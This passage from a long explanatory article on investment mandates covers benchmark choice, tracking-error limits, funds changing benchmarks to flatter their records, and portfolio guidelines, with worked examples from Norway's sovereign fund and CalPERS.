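| Portfolio | Expected return | Volatility | Return above benchmark | Tracking error | Information ratio |
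|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 3.6% | 9.6% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Manager's | 4.7% | 12.3% | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.23 |
| Owner's ideal | 3.7% | 7.8% | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

A manager that gave this owner exactly what it wanted would look bad against the benchmark, because its portfolio would stray further from the benchmark than the self-interested manager's and earn almost no extra return. Yet in a bad year, two standard deviations below the average, the owner's ideal portfolio loses only 12 percent, while the self-interested manager's loses about 20 percent.

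The extra risk comes from bets that move with the benchmark. A portfolio's variance is the benchmark's variance, plus the variance of the active positions, plus twice their covariance. For the manager's portfolio, these terms are 91, 22 and 39 squared percentage points, which add up to 152. The manager considers only the variance of its active positions. The covariance term arises mainly because the manager added shares to a benchmark already heavily invested in them, and the owner bears that risk.

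### Can the owner correct for this?

If the owner can predict the manager's tilts, it can choose a benchmark that offsets them. In the example, the owner would set the benchmark at 18 percent shares, 62 percent bonds and 20 percent real estate. The manager would add its usual tilts and arrive at 39/27/34, the mix the owner wanted.

This solution is fragile because it depends on knowing how cautious the manager is. A manager twice as averse to risk would make tilts half as large and end up at 28/45/27. The owner also has to share the manager's forecasts. And if the manager cannot sell short, the benchmark limits its tilts. For example, if the benchmark has 20 percent in bonds, the manager cannot hold 35 points less than that.

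Another approach is to make the manager care about total risk as well. Chow's *Portfolio Selection Based on Return, Risk, and Relative Performance* proposed an objective that penalises both total variance and tracking error. With equal weight on each, the manager in the three-asset example holds 60 percent shares, 16 percent bonds and 24 percent real estate, halfway between the two earlier portfolios. Volatility falls from 12.3 to 9.7 percent. Paying the manager entirely on total return would close the gap if the owner could adjust the manager's share for any difference in their risk aversion.

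A third option is to require the portfolio to have the same total volatility as the benchmark. Norges Bank Investment Management tested this with and without private information, using the Sharpe ratio (the return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility). The private information was worth about 2 percent a year to an investor who used it fully.

| Who chooses the portfolio | Sharpe ratio without private information | Sharpe ratio with it |
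|---|---|---|
| Owner, for itself | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Manager, against the 60/40 benchmark | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| The same manager, with total volatility fixed | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The volatility rule repairs all the damage when the manager has no private information, which is when the owner has least reason to hire one. When the manager does have private information, the rule makes no difference, because it often forces the manager to ignore that information. An owner investing alone without the information achieves a ratio of 0.35. Hiring the informed manager raises this to 0.37 before fees, a fifth of the possible improvement. These ratios come from one small example, but simulations with more assets produced similar results for the volatility rule.

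### The case for having a benchmark anyway

Even so, without a benchmark an owner would find it nearly impossible to tell skill from a rising market. Suppose a manager beats its benchmark by 1 percentage point a year, with an annual tracking error of 2 points, in a market with annual volatility of 15 points. Its average lead over the benchmark would take about 16 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. The same test on total return would take about 900 years, even if the owner knew the market's true long-run average. Both periods are too long to be practical, though 16 years is within the length of a career.

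Holmström argued in 1979 that a principal gains by including in the contract any observable signal that moves with the agent's results. Subtracting the market's return from the manager's results spares the manager a risk it cannot control. The benchmark also gives the manager a default portfolio when it has no strong opinion, and shows the owner where most of the money will be invested.

It is less clear whether a benchmark makes a manager work harder. The irrelevance result showed that it does not when the fee is linear and the manager has complete freedom to trade. But according to Norges Bank Investment Management, Li and Tiwari found in 2009 that a bonus for beating a well-designed benchmark, one that cannot fall below zero, can give the manager a strong incentive to gather information.

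Kashyap and colleagues (2023) offer a different reason. In their model, the manager can earn extra returns by lending securities, trading cheaply and supplying liquidity to other investors. This work takes more of the manager's time when the position is larger. Because the manager does all the work and receives only part of the benefit, it holds less of the risky asset than the owner would like. The owner cannot see the portfolio, so it cannot order the manager to hold more.

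In Kashyap and colleagues' model, the manager receives a share a of the fund's return, minus b times the benchmark's return, plus a fixed amount. If it holds x units of the market, its own exposure to the market is a·x − b. Suppose a is 0.6 and the manager wants an exposure of 0.6. With no benchmark, it holds 1 unit. If the owner sets b at 0.3, the manager holds 1.5 units, because 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.3 is also 0.6. Subtracting the benchmark's return offsets part of the manager's risk, so the manager takes a larger position.

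This is the mechanism behind Roll's result, but here it can benefit the owner. Tying pay to a benchmark protects managers from market risk, and this protection helps an owner whose manager would otherwise take too little of that risk but harms one whose manager already takes too much. An owner therefore needs some idea of which kind of manager it has before deciding how much of the pay should depend on relative return.

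### Benchmarks that do not fit

A pension fund with a separate account can insist on a benchmark, but mutual funds choose their own and often choose a poor match, perhaps deliberately. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified American share funds named a benchmark that did not match their actual style. A fund might, for instance, hold small companies but compare itself with large ones. Funds that beat a mismatched benchmark still attracted more money, even after Sensoy accounted for performance measures that better captured their style.

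Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that the share of fund assets held by funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 45 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2020. Most of the decline came from specialised funds that switched to a benchmark matching their style.

An easy benchmark can make a bond fund's performance look better than it is. According to *Credit Where It's Not Due*, active bond funds beat their declared benchmarks by 3 percent over 36 months, but this lead was entirely explained by the benchmarks carrying less systematic risk than the funds. The same funds underperformed benchmarks whose returns moved more closely with their own.

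A manager can beat its benchmark without skill by holding riskier assets than the benchmark does. Suppose a manager puts 80 percent of a portfolio in the benchmark's bonds and 20 percent in riskier bonds that yield 5 percentage points more. In years without defaults, it beats the benchmark by 1 point a year, so after three such years it is about 3 points ahead. An owner can look for this by checking which index the manager's past returns have followed most closely. If that index is not the one in the contract, the manager should have to explain why.

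### Benchmarks that change after the fact

US rules let a mutual fund change its benchmark with little justification and then compare its past returns with the new index. The fund has to show the previous benchmark for only one year. *Moving the Goalposts?* (Mullally and Rossi, 2025) uses hand-collected prospectus data to show that funds exploit these rules by adding indexes with lower past returns and dropping indexes with higher ones.

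*How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmark at least once between 2006 and 2018. Those funds made 2.27 changes on average.

| Period before the change | How far the added index trailed the fund's existing one |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.83 percent |
| 5 years | 2.39 percent |
| 10 years | 4.81 percent |

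After a typical change of benchmark, a fund that had trailed its old index by 3 points over ten years would appear to be almost 2 points ahead of its new one. Over the next five years, funds that changed benchmark attracted $70 million more than funds that did not. Funds were more likely to change if they had poor results, charged high fees or were sold through brokers.

Some of these changes may have been honest corrections of the kind Chen and colleagues describe. But the shortfall was even larger when Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with those that best matched each fund's strategy, which is hard to explain if the funds were mainly trying to improve the fit. A fund can also correct an old mismatch in a year when the correction happens to improve its record.

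Mullally and Rossi propose requiring funds to compare past returns only with the benchmark they named at the time. An owner can write the same rule into a mandate. The manager may propose a new benchmark, but the owner has to agree to it, and it applies only from the date of the change. Earlier returns are still compared with the old benchmark. The owner should follow this rule too, since a board embarrassed by a bad appointment also has reason to prefer an easier comparison.

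### When many owners choose the same benchmark

One account is too small for its choice of benchmark to move prices, but all the accounts together are large enough. In slides for an earlier version of their paper, Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2021) estimated that managers ran about $10 trillion against the S&P 500 and another $8.6 trillion against FTSE Russell indexes.

A manager with a benchmark starts from the benchmark portfolio, x_B, before forming any view about prices. Part of its demand for the shares in the index therefore does not depend on their price, and those shares are in effect unavailable to other investors. Suppose investors expect a share to pay 100 next year and, without any benchmarking, would pay 95 for it, with the difference of 5 compensating them for risk. If benchmarks tie up 30 percent of the shares and nothing about the company changes, other investors bear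 only 70 percent of the risk. In the simple pricing formula that Norges Bank Investment Management sets out, the compensation falls to 3.5, the price rises to 96.5, and the expected return drops from 5.3 to 3.6 percent.

*Benchmarking Intensity* (Pavlova and Sikorskaya, 2023) measured how much benchmarked money follows a share by adding up the share's weights in all benchmarks, counting each benchmark in proportion to the money that follows it. The study looked at companies near the boundary between the Russell 1000 index of large companies and the Russell 2000 index of smaller ones. These companies are similar in size, but different amounts of money follow the two indexes. Both active and passive managers bought shares that joined their benchmarks and sold those that left. An increase in the benchmarked money following a share lowered its future returns.

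A share's price jumps less than it used to when the share joins a famous index. According to *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), studies of companies that joined the S&P 500 in the late 1970s and early 1980s found abnormal returns of roughly 3 percent on the first trading day after the announcement, some of which later reversed. Trading around the changes has since grown relative to normal volume. Traders who buy in advance may now spread the effect over a longer period, so a smaller jump does not prove that benchmarks have stopped affecting prices. The effect can still be large in the bond market. Calomiris and colleagues, cited by Kashyap and colleagues, found that companies in emerging markets could borrow about 1 percentage point more cheaply by issuing bonds that qualified for major international indexes.

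A mandate's list of permitted assets can have the same effect as its benchmark. In the model of *The Price of Permission* (2026), investors require a lower return on an asset when more of them have permission to hold it, so a widely copied list would raise the prices of the assets on it.

Each owner has good reason to ignore its contract's effect on asset prices, because its own account is too small to move them. But when every owner uses a benchmark to encourage its manager to hold more, the managers crowd into the same assets and drive down the expected return. Each manager then does the same work for a smaller reward, which makes every owner's incentive contract less effective. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that a planner setting all the contracts together would choose less benchmarking and weaker performance pay than owners choose individually.

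That conclusion depends on what managers do to earn their fees. Sockin and Xiaolan, who modelled managers that pay to acquire information, found that the planner would want more benchmarking, not less. Theorists also disagree about whether benchmarks make prices less informative. Breugem and Buss argue that they do, because managers buy index members regardless of the news about them. Leippold and Rohner (2008), in *Equilibrium Implications of Delegated Asset Management under Benchmarking*, found that delegation with benchmarks made prices more informative, because delegation in their model gives money to people who do research. Both sides agree that assets in the benchmark have lower expected returns, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence for any claim about the right amount of benchmarking.

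Limits on how far a manager may stray from its benchmark create a further distortion. Buffa, Vayanos and Woolley (2022), in *Asset Management Contracts and Equilibrium Prices*, give the example of managers who must keep each industry within 5 percentage points of its weight in the index. They think an industry is overpriced, so they hold 5 percent in it when the index has 10. Its price then rises until it makes up 20 percent of the index. Their holding has grown to about 10 percent, but the rule now requires at least 15. They have to buy more at the higher price, which pushes it up further.

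Buffa and colleagues found signs of this in the trades of American share funds from 1999 to 2018. In the fifth of funds with the lowest tracking error, managers closed 40 percent of their underweight positions in shares that had done well, over the six months of the rise and the six months after it. They closed only 20 percent of those in shares that had done badly. In the model, an owner accepts this cost because it can't be sure its manager is skilled. A 5-point band is the best choice for an owner who believes that between 20 and 40 percent of managers have no skill. That estimate is pessimistic, and Buffa and colleagues suggest that managers may impose part of the band on themselves, because they fear for their reputations if they fall too far behind the index.

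## Setting the tracking-error limit

An owner can limit a manager's departures from the benchmark one position at a time, as the 5-point industry bands do, or put a single cap on their combined effect, measured as tracking error. The formula is

TE = √[(w − w_B)′Σ(w − w_B)],

where w lists the portfolio's weights, w_B lists the benchmark's, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the assets' returns. If the assets are uncorrelated, the calculation is short: multiply each active weight by the asset's volatility, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The manager in the three-asset example had active weights of +21 points in shares, −35 in bonds and +14 in real estate, with volatilities of 15, 8 and 14 percent. The products are 3.2, 2.8 and 2.0 percentage points. Their squares add up to about 22, so the tracking error is about 4.7 percent.

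Correlations can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a manager holds 65 percent shares and 35 percent bonds against a 60/40 benchmark, with the same volatilities as above.

| Assumed correlation between shares and bonds | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |

When shares and bonds rise and fall together, the effects of the extra shares and the missing bonds on the portfolio's return relative to its benchmark partly cancel out. Under a limit of 0.9 points, this portfolio complies in two of the three cases and breaks the mandate in the other, although its holdings are the same in all three.

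### Forecast and realised tracking error

Owners need both forecast and realised tracking error, which serve different purposes. Forecast tracking error is calculated by applying an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ to the portfolio the manager holds today. Realised tracking error is the standard deviation of the differences between the portfolio's and the benchmark's returns over a past period.

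Forecast tracking error works better as a limit than realised tracking error because the manager can calculate it before trading and reduce it by trading. If two months of returns far from the benchmark's push the realised figure over the limit, the manager can only wait for those months to drop out of the measurement period.

The realised figure belongs in the review, as a rough test of the forecast. If the true tracking error is 2 percent, three years of monthly returns will produce a realised figure between about 1.5 and 2.5 percent 95 percent of the time, assuming independent months and a bell curve. A realised 2.4 percent is therefore no evidence against a forecast of 2, while 3.5 percent strongly suggests that the model is missing something. The realised figure also leaves out steady underperformance, because a standard deviation measures variation around the average. A manager who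 trails the benchmark by exactly 0.2 points every month loses 2.4 points a year to it but has a realised tracking error of zero.

### Whose model, and how long a memory?

The forecast depends on how much history the model uses. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) estimates the Norwegian fund's volatility from market conditions over the past three years. Other models use shorter periods or give recent months more weight.

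Suppose a manager has a limit of 2 percent and holdings that produce a tracking error of 1.5 percent in calm markets. Volatility then doubles for six months, and the manager does not trade. A model that weights the past three years equally now gives a tracking error of 1.8 percent, while a one-year model gives 2.4 percent, which breaches the limit. Two years after markets calm down, the three-year model still gives 1.8 percent, and the one-year model is back at 1.5 percent.

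Neither window suits every purpose. During the turbulent months the manager's actual risk was 3 percent, which the slow model largely missed. The fast model's estimate was closer, but using it might have forced the manager to sell at the worst time, along with every other manager whose model gave the same signal.

A manager that runs its own risk model can fit a position it wants under the limit by changing the model's assumptions. Under CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026), the staff who manage the fund develop the method for measuring active risk, an outside consultant reviews the method and its main assumptions, and other consultants give a second opinion on the inputs for private assets. The policy warns that the calculated figure may change simply because someone has updated the model. A mandate that sets a limit of "2 percent" therefore leaves part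 of that limit undefined unless it also names the model, its window and the person who may change them.

### What a 2 percent cap does

Suppose the owner in the three-asset example caps tracking error at 2 percent. Without a cap the manager would choose 4.7 percent, so it multiplies every active weight by 2/4.7, or about 0.43. The active weights become +9, −15 and +6 percentage points, and the portfolio holds 69 percent shares, 25 percent bonds and 6 percent real estate.

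| Rule | Shares / bonds / real estate | Return above benchmark | Tracking error | Total volatility | Chance of losing more than 10% in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the benchmark | 60/40/0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 7.7% |
| No limit | 81/5/14 | 1.09 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 11.7% |
| Tracking error up to 2% | 69/25/6 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 9.2% |
| The same, and volatility no higher than the benchmark's | 61/27/12 | 0.34 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 7.2% |
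| Owner's ideal | 39/27/34 | 0.11 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 4.0% |

The cap makes the manager's bets smaller but doesn't change their direction. The manager still adds shares to a benchmark that is already heavy in them because, as Roll showed, the manager ignores the benchmark's own risk. Total volatility is therefore still a percentage point above the benchmark's. The information ratio stays at 0.23 because excess return and tracking error fall in the same proportion.

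The owner's ideal portfolio has a tracking error of 5.9 percent, which is above the cap, so the manager cannot hold it. A tracking-error limit can keep a manager close to the benchmark, but that helps the owner little if the benchmark is a poor fit for the owner's needs.

### Adding a limit on total volatility

Portfolios with the same tracking error, such as 2 percent, can differ in total risk. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, showed that these portfolios form an ellipse on a chart of expected return against total risk. The ellipse is flat, so a manager can move along it to a much less volatile portfolio while giving up comparatively little return. Jorion proposes adding a second limit, on the portfolio's total volatility.

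In the fourth row of the table, the owner keeps the 2 percent cap and also requires total volatility no higher than the benchmark's. The manager's bets therefore have to offset some of the benchmark's risk. The manager can add only 1 point of shares instead of 9, and puts 12 percent in real estate instead of 6. Compared with the tracking-error cap alone, this lowers expected return by 0.13 points and volatility by 1 point. A loss of more than 10 percent is slightly less likely than if the manager had held the benchmark.

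This works because the 60/40 benchmark is inefficient. It leaves out real estate, so other portfolios have a higher expected return at the same volatility. If the benchmark were the best portfolio at its level of risk, a manager without private information would have nothing to gain under the double limit. In the earlier simulations, the volatility limit did not improve results for a manager with private information. Norges Bank Investment Management adds that short-term volatility is a poor measure of risk for an owner with a long horizon. The volatility limit therefore suits an owner with a crude benchmark and modest expectations of its manager's forecasts.

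Others prefer to pair the tracking-error limit with a cap on value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small probability. *How risk managers should fix tracking error volatility and value-at-risk constraints* argues that this is usually better than a cap on variance. Unlike variance, value-at-risk takes expected return into account, so the manager may take a little more volatility if the expected return is high enough. The paper also recommends a minimum tracking error as well as a maximum. A minimum discourages closet indexing, but it also forces managers to take active positions when they have no investment ideas.

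A tracking-error limit can conflict with a value-at-risk limit. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest value-at-risk attainable at each level of tracking error. An owner can use this to check that at least one portfolio meets both limits.

### How large should the limit be?

An owner can start from the worst result it would tolerate. Suppose it is willing to trail the benchmark by more than 3 points in only one year out of 20. On a bell curve, the one-in-20 bad year lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If T is the tracking error and IR the information ratio the owner expects, the average lead is IR × T, so the largest acceptable tracking error is

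T = 3 / (1.645 − IR).

| Expected information ratio | Largest tracking error | Expected lead over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The right tracking-error limit depends little on the manager's skill, because luck affects any single year's performance much more than skill does. An owner that is unsure whether its manager is good can still set a sensible limit if it is honest about how much underperformance it would tolerate.

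An asset owner can also start from the return it needs. If it wants to beat the benchmark by 0.5 points a year and expects an information ratio of 0.2, it needs a tracking error of 2.5 percent. It would then trail the benchmark by at least 3.6 points in about one year out of 20. If it can tolerate a shortfall of only 3 points, it has to lower the target, find a manager with a higher expected information ratio or accept a larger shortfall.

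The period over which the owner judges performance also matters. A manager with a tracking error of 2 percent and an information ratio of 0.2 has a one-in-20 chance of trailing its benchmark by about 4.5 points or more over three years. An owner that dismisses any manager 4 or more points behind after three years would dismiss this one about one time in 15, even though it is adding value.

The calculation of expected extra return should use the tracking error the manager will actually run. This is normally below the limit, because a manager at the limit will breach it the next time volatility rises. CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* charts the extra return it would expect at different levels of tracking error, assuming an information ratio of 0.2 after costs. Its chief investment officer, Stephen Gilmore, has said that the fund's new approach can add 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year,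 according to *How CalPERS aims to add 50-60 bps using TPA*. At an information ratio of 0.2, that would require a tracking error of 2.5 to 3 percent.

A pension fund may care more about its total return than about the gap to its benchmark, which is the risk considered so far. *Delegated Investing and Optimal Risk Budgets* (Starck, 2008) sets the tracking-error limit to minimise the chance that the total return falls below a chosen target. In the three-asset example, the best limit depends heavily on that target. A limit of about 2.4 percent minimises the chance of any loss, but lowers it only from 35.3 to 35.0 percent. To minimise the chance of losing more than 10 percent, the owner would allow no tracking error, because this manager's bets always add to the risk of a large loss.

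### What the other rules cost

The information ratio in these sums has to be the one the manager can achieve under the whole mandate, including its bans and caps. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002) proposed a way to estimate what such rules cost. They started from an older approximation known as the fundamental law of active management and added one term:

IR = TC × IC × √N.

IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the actual results. N is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a year. TC, the transfer coefficient, measures how fully the portfolio reflects those forecasts. It is the correlation, after adjusting for risk, between the active weights the manager wants and the ones it holds. An unconstrained manager has a transfer coefficient of 1. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with the results and it makes 100 independent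 bets a year, its information ratio is 0.05 × √100, or 0.5. If rules cut the transfer coefficient to 0.6, the information ratio falls to 0.3.

Suppose the guidelines in the three-asset example forbid assets outside the benchmark. The manager then can't buy real estate and can only swap bonds for shares. Under the 2 percent tracking-error cap, it moves 12 percentage points from bonds to shares, and so holds 72 percent shares and 28 percent bonds. Its expected lead over the benchmark falls from 0.47 to 0.41 percentage points and its information ratio from 0.23 to 0.21, so the transfer coefficient is 0.88. On a $100 million account, the ban costs about $55,000 a year in expected return.

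The ban also raises the portfolio's total volatility from 10.6 to 11.0 percent, despite looking cautious. The manager can still take 2 percent of tracking error and now takes all of it in shares.

A ban on short selling can reduce performance much more in a portfolio of many shares. If a company makes up 0.1 percent of the index, the manager can be at most 0.1 percentage points underweight in it, however bad its forecast. Raising the tracking-error limit does not change this, so the manager has to take the extra risk where the ban leaves room rather than where its forecasts are strongest. Clarke and colleagues also pointed out that a heavily constrained manager can forecast well and still perform poorly. An owner that plans to raise the limit should first check whether other rules are holding the manager back.

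### Several managers under one owner

Most large owners have several managers. Suppose four managers each run a quarter of the money with a tracking error of 4 percent and an information ratio of 0.3. Each expects to beat its benchmark by 1.2 points, so the owner expects a gain of 1.2 points over the benchmark on the whole fund. But the fund's tracking error depends on how closely the managers' results against their benchmarks move together.

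| Correlation between any two managers' active returns | Tracking error of the whole fund | Information ratio of the whole fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.30 |

An owner willing to accept a tracking error of 2 percent on the whole fund could give each of four equally weighted managers a limit of 4 percent if their bets were independent. If the correlation between those bets then rises to 0.5 in a crisis, the fund's tracking error rises to 3.2 percent while every manager is still within its limit. Only someone who measures the combined portfolio will notice. The owner also has to check that the managers' benchmarks together match the fund's own, since any gap is a bet that no manager is responsible for.

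Managers who each optimise alone can also waste part of the risk the owner allows them. For example, each of the four managers might have two ideas, one specific to its own market and the other a bet on stronger economic growth that all four share. The five distinct ideas are independent, and each has an information ratio of 0.3. A manager looking only at its own account divides its risk equally between its two ideas. In the owner's fund, the four specific bets diversify one another, but the four growth bets add up to one large position.

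With a fund tracking error of 2 percent, the owner can expect a lead of about 1.1 points over the benchmark. If someone coordinated the managers and spread the risk evenly over the five ideas, the expected lead would be 1.3 points at the same tracking error. To do this, the owner would raise each manager's limit from 2.5 to 3.7 percent but hold each manager's growth bet to a quarter of the size of their specific bet. Tightening all four limits equally would shrink the good bets along with the redundant ones.

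In practice the owner rarely knows its managers' ideas this well. Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2008) studied a chief investment officer who hires a separate manager for each asset class. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, they found that well-designed benchmarks can offset the diversification lost when each manager optimises within its own class. The benchmarks can also correct for a manager's shorter horizon, but the officer again has to know something about the managers' preferences to design them.

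Owners have nevertheless moved towards more managers. Blake and colleagues (2013) followed British pension funds as they switched from managers who ran everything to specialists, and from single specialists to several competing ones. The specialists performed better, and splitting the money kept each account from growing too large to trade well. In return, the funds accepted weaker coordination and used risk controls to limit its effects.

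### Norway's limit and how little of it the fund uses

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global had an expected tracking error of 0.33 percentage points on 30 June 2026, against a limit of 1.25, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. The figure ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 during the first half of the year and averaged 0.42 in 2025. On a portfolio of 22.7 trillion kroner, 0.33 points is about 75 billion kroner, and the full limit would be about 284 billion.

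The fund's 0.28-point shortfall in 2025 was therefore about two-thirds of one standard deviation, an ordinary result for the risk it was taking. Over the past 20 years the fund has beaten its benchmark by an average of 0.12 points a year, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). The ministry has not changed the scope for deviation since 2016, and in March 2026 it decided to keep it, agreeing with the bank that the scope was sufficient.

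A limit almost four times the risk the bank is taking does little to restrain it in normal times, since it could triple its active bets in a calm market and still comply. But volatility could also nearly quadruple before the present holdings broke the limit, so the bank is unlikely to have to sell in a crisis merely because the model's estimate of risk has risen.

Other limits narrow this gap. The ministry requires the fund to hold between 60 and 80 percent in shares, which limits its total market risk. The bank's board requires at least 60 percent of the share portfolio to overlap with the index, and Norges Bank Investment Management put the overlap at 87 percent at the end of 2025. Overlap is a crude measure, but it does not depend on a risk model, so calm markets or a change in the estimation window cannot make the portfolio look closer to the index than it is. The board also caps expected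 shortfall against the benchmark, which averages relative losses over the worst weeks since 2007, because tracking error is a poor measure of rare large losses.

The ministry has changed what the limit covers. Institutional Investor's *Norway Revises PF Management Mandate* reported that an earlier mandate set the limit at 1 percent and required Norges Bank to add limits for risks that tracking error did not capture. The ministry used to leave real estate out of the calculation. In a submission quoted in the Norwegian Government's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Norges Bank said that unlisted investments were much harder to manage within a narrow limit on relative volatility, but that a limit covering only part of the fund was less than ideal. The calculation now includes all of the fund's investments, measured against an index of listed shares and bonds.

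### CalPERS and the total portfolio approach

CalPERS has built its investment policy around a tracking-error limit. Its board used to set a target and a range for each asset class. CalPERS's *Total Fund Policy Review* (2026) confirms that the investment committee has replaced those targets with a reference portfolio and a limit on active risk, CalPERS's term for tracking error against that portfolio. Staff decide everything else, including how much to put into private equity or property. CalPERS calls this a total portfolio approach because staff are supposed to judge each investment by what it adds to the whole fund.

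CalPERS's reference portfolio, which became the fund's benchmark on 1 July 2026, holds 75 percent world shares and 25 percent US Treasury bonds. The fund's *Reference Portfolio Benchmark Transition* (2026) specifies a custom share index that leaves out the companies CalPERS excludes.

CalPERS limits active risk to 4 percentage points, and its *Asset Liability Management* (2025) explains how the staff chose that limit. They converted all the old ranges into a single figure and found that the previous policy had in effect allowed about 4.5 points, of which the portfolio was using about 2.3. They expected to use between 2.5 and 3.5 under the new approach and proposed 4 as a reasonable ceiling. They based the limit on existing practice and the risk the board said it could bear, rather than on a formula. On 30 June 2026, the day before the policy took effect, active risk was still below the expected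 range, according to CalPERS's *Trust Level Review* (2026).

The figure is not directly comparable with a share manager's tracking error, because every investment outside the two indexes counts as active risk. The 4 points therefore have to cover private equity, property, private loans, borrowing and stock-picking together.

The limit also constrains total risk only loosely. Suppose the reference portfolio has a volatility of 12 percent. Adding 4 points of active risk raises total volatility to about 12.6 percent if the active risk is uncorrelated with the portfolio, and to 16 percent if it is perfectly correlated. CalPERS notes that some active strategies can reduce the fund's overall risk. The staff therefore also watch the whole portfolio's share-market exposure, expressed as a percentage in shares. It stood at 74.6 percent in June, within an operating range of 70 to 80. Monitoring it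 partly serves the same purpose as Jorion's second limit.

Private assets make active risk harder to measure. Their reported values lag behind the market, so the realised gap between the fund and its reference portfolio partly reflects late valuations. The lag can also push the fund towards its limit even if it makes no trades. Suppose a fund has 30 percent in private assets, and public markets fall by 20 percent before anyone revises the private valuations. The private share rises to 35 percent, and the fund looks further from its reference portfolio. Under the CalPERS policy, staff should give such swings a chance to reverse before responding.

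CalPERS has much less headroom than Norway. If its active risk is 3 points, the middle of its expected range, a one-third rise in volatility would take it to the limit without any change in its holdings. The limit is soft. Staff who exceed it must notify the committee, explain the cause and discuss what to do, taking into account trading costs and how easily they can sell. The committee will then have to decide whether the staff took more risk or the market became more volatile, relying on a model that the staff maintain and the consultant checks.

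## Writing the guidelines

Because a tracking-error limit depends on a risk model, owners add guidelines about the holdings themselves. The custodian can check most of these from a list of what the portfolio owns.

### What the usual rules are for

The rules in this table are illustrative, and each covers something that a tracking-error limit leaves open.

| Guideline | Example | What a tracking-error limit leaves open |
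|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | Only shares listed on exchanges the owner has named | A small holding that the custodian cannot value or the law forbids |
| Issuer cap | At most 5 percent in one company | The collapse of a company whose price had been calm |
| Sector cap | Within 5 points of the sector's weight in the benchmark | Companies that moved separately in good years but fall together |
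| Credit quality | At least 90 percent in highly rated bonds | Defaults, which may not show in past prices |
| Duration | Within half a year of the benchmark's | A large move in interest rates after quiet years |
| Liquidity | At least 80 percent saleable within ten trading days | Whether anyone will buy |
| Derivatives and borrowing | Total exposure no larger than the portfolio | Large positions that normally cancel out |
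| Exclusions | No tobacco companies | Objections that have nothing to do with risk |

An issuer cap limits the damage from any one default. Suppose a manager puts 10 percent of a bond portfolio in one company that has a 1 percent chance of defaulting this year, and a default would destroy 60 percent of the bonds' value. A model fitted to years in which the company paid on time will miss most of this risk. With a cap of 0.5 percent, the manager would have to spread the same money over 20 such companies. The expected loss is still 0.06 percent of the portfolio a year, but a single default now costs 0.3 percent instead of 6 percent.

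Duration is roughly the percentage of its value a bond loses when its yield rises by 1 percentage point. If a model estimates that yields move by 0.5 points in a typical year, a manager with a 1-point tracking-error limit can hold bonds with a duration two years longer than the benchmark's. If yields then rise by 2 points, the portfolio falls about 4 points further than the benchmark. If the guidelines also required duration to stay within half a year of the benchmark's, the difference would be at most about 1 point.

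To judge liquidity, the owner also needs to know how much the manager holds for other clients. If a share trades $1 million a day and the manager can sell a fifth of that volume without moving the price, a $4 million holding takes 20 trading days to sell. If the manager runs ten identical accounts and has to sell the holding in all of them, it takes 200. FCLTGlobal's *Long-Term Model for Institutional Investment Mandates*, a menu of contract provisions, suggests a cap, in dollars or as a share of the market, on the total money a manager runs in a strategy that is hard to trade.

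Derivatives and borrowing allow a manager to build positions much larger than the account. For example, the manager of a $100 million portfolio could sell short $100 million of one government bond and use the proceeds to buy a nearly identical one. If the difference between the two bonds' returns has a volatility of 0.5 percent, the trade alone produces only 0.5 points of tracking error. But if a panic moves the two prices 5 percent apart in the wrong direction, the owner loses $5 million. A cap on total exposure would restrict this trade because both positions count toward the cap.

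Exclusions create tracking error unless the owner also takes the excluded shares out of the benchmark. ICGN and GISD Alliance's *Model Mandate* (2022), a set of draft clauses from an investor network and a UN-convened group of business leaders, has two versions of an exclusion clause, one with criteria for the manager to apply and one with a list of named companies. The list takes more work to maintain, but the manager doesn't have to interpret it. In both versions, the owner may change the restrictions at any time, and the manager has an agreed number of days to comply.

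### Turning a phrase into a test

Many bond mandates call for a portfolio that is "predominantly investment grade". Investment grade means a rating of BBB− or higher from agencies such as S&P and Fitch, or the equivalent Baa3 or higher from Moody's. Bonds with lower ratings are called high yield. "Predominantly" could mean 51 percent or 95, and the agencies often rate the same bond differently. A testable clause has to specify at least the minimum percentage and which rating counts when the agencies disagree.

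| Part of the rule | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Measure | Bonds whose middle rating from the three agencies is BBB− or higher. If only two agencies rate a bond, the lower rating counts; if only one does, that rating counts. Unrated bonds do not qualify, but cash does. |
| Denominator | The market value of the whole portfolio, including cash |
| Limit | At least 90 percent |
| Data source | The custodian's prices and the agencies' latest published ratings |
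| Time of test | Before each order and at the close of each business day |
| Funds and derivatives | A fund counts according to its latest published holdings, and a credit derivative as if the portfolio held the bond behind it. |
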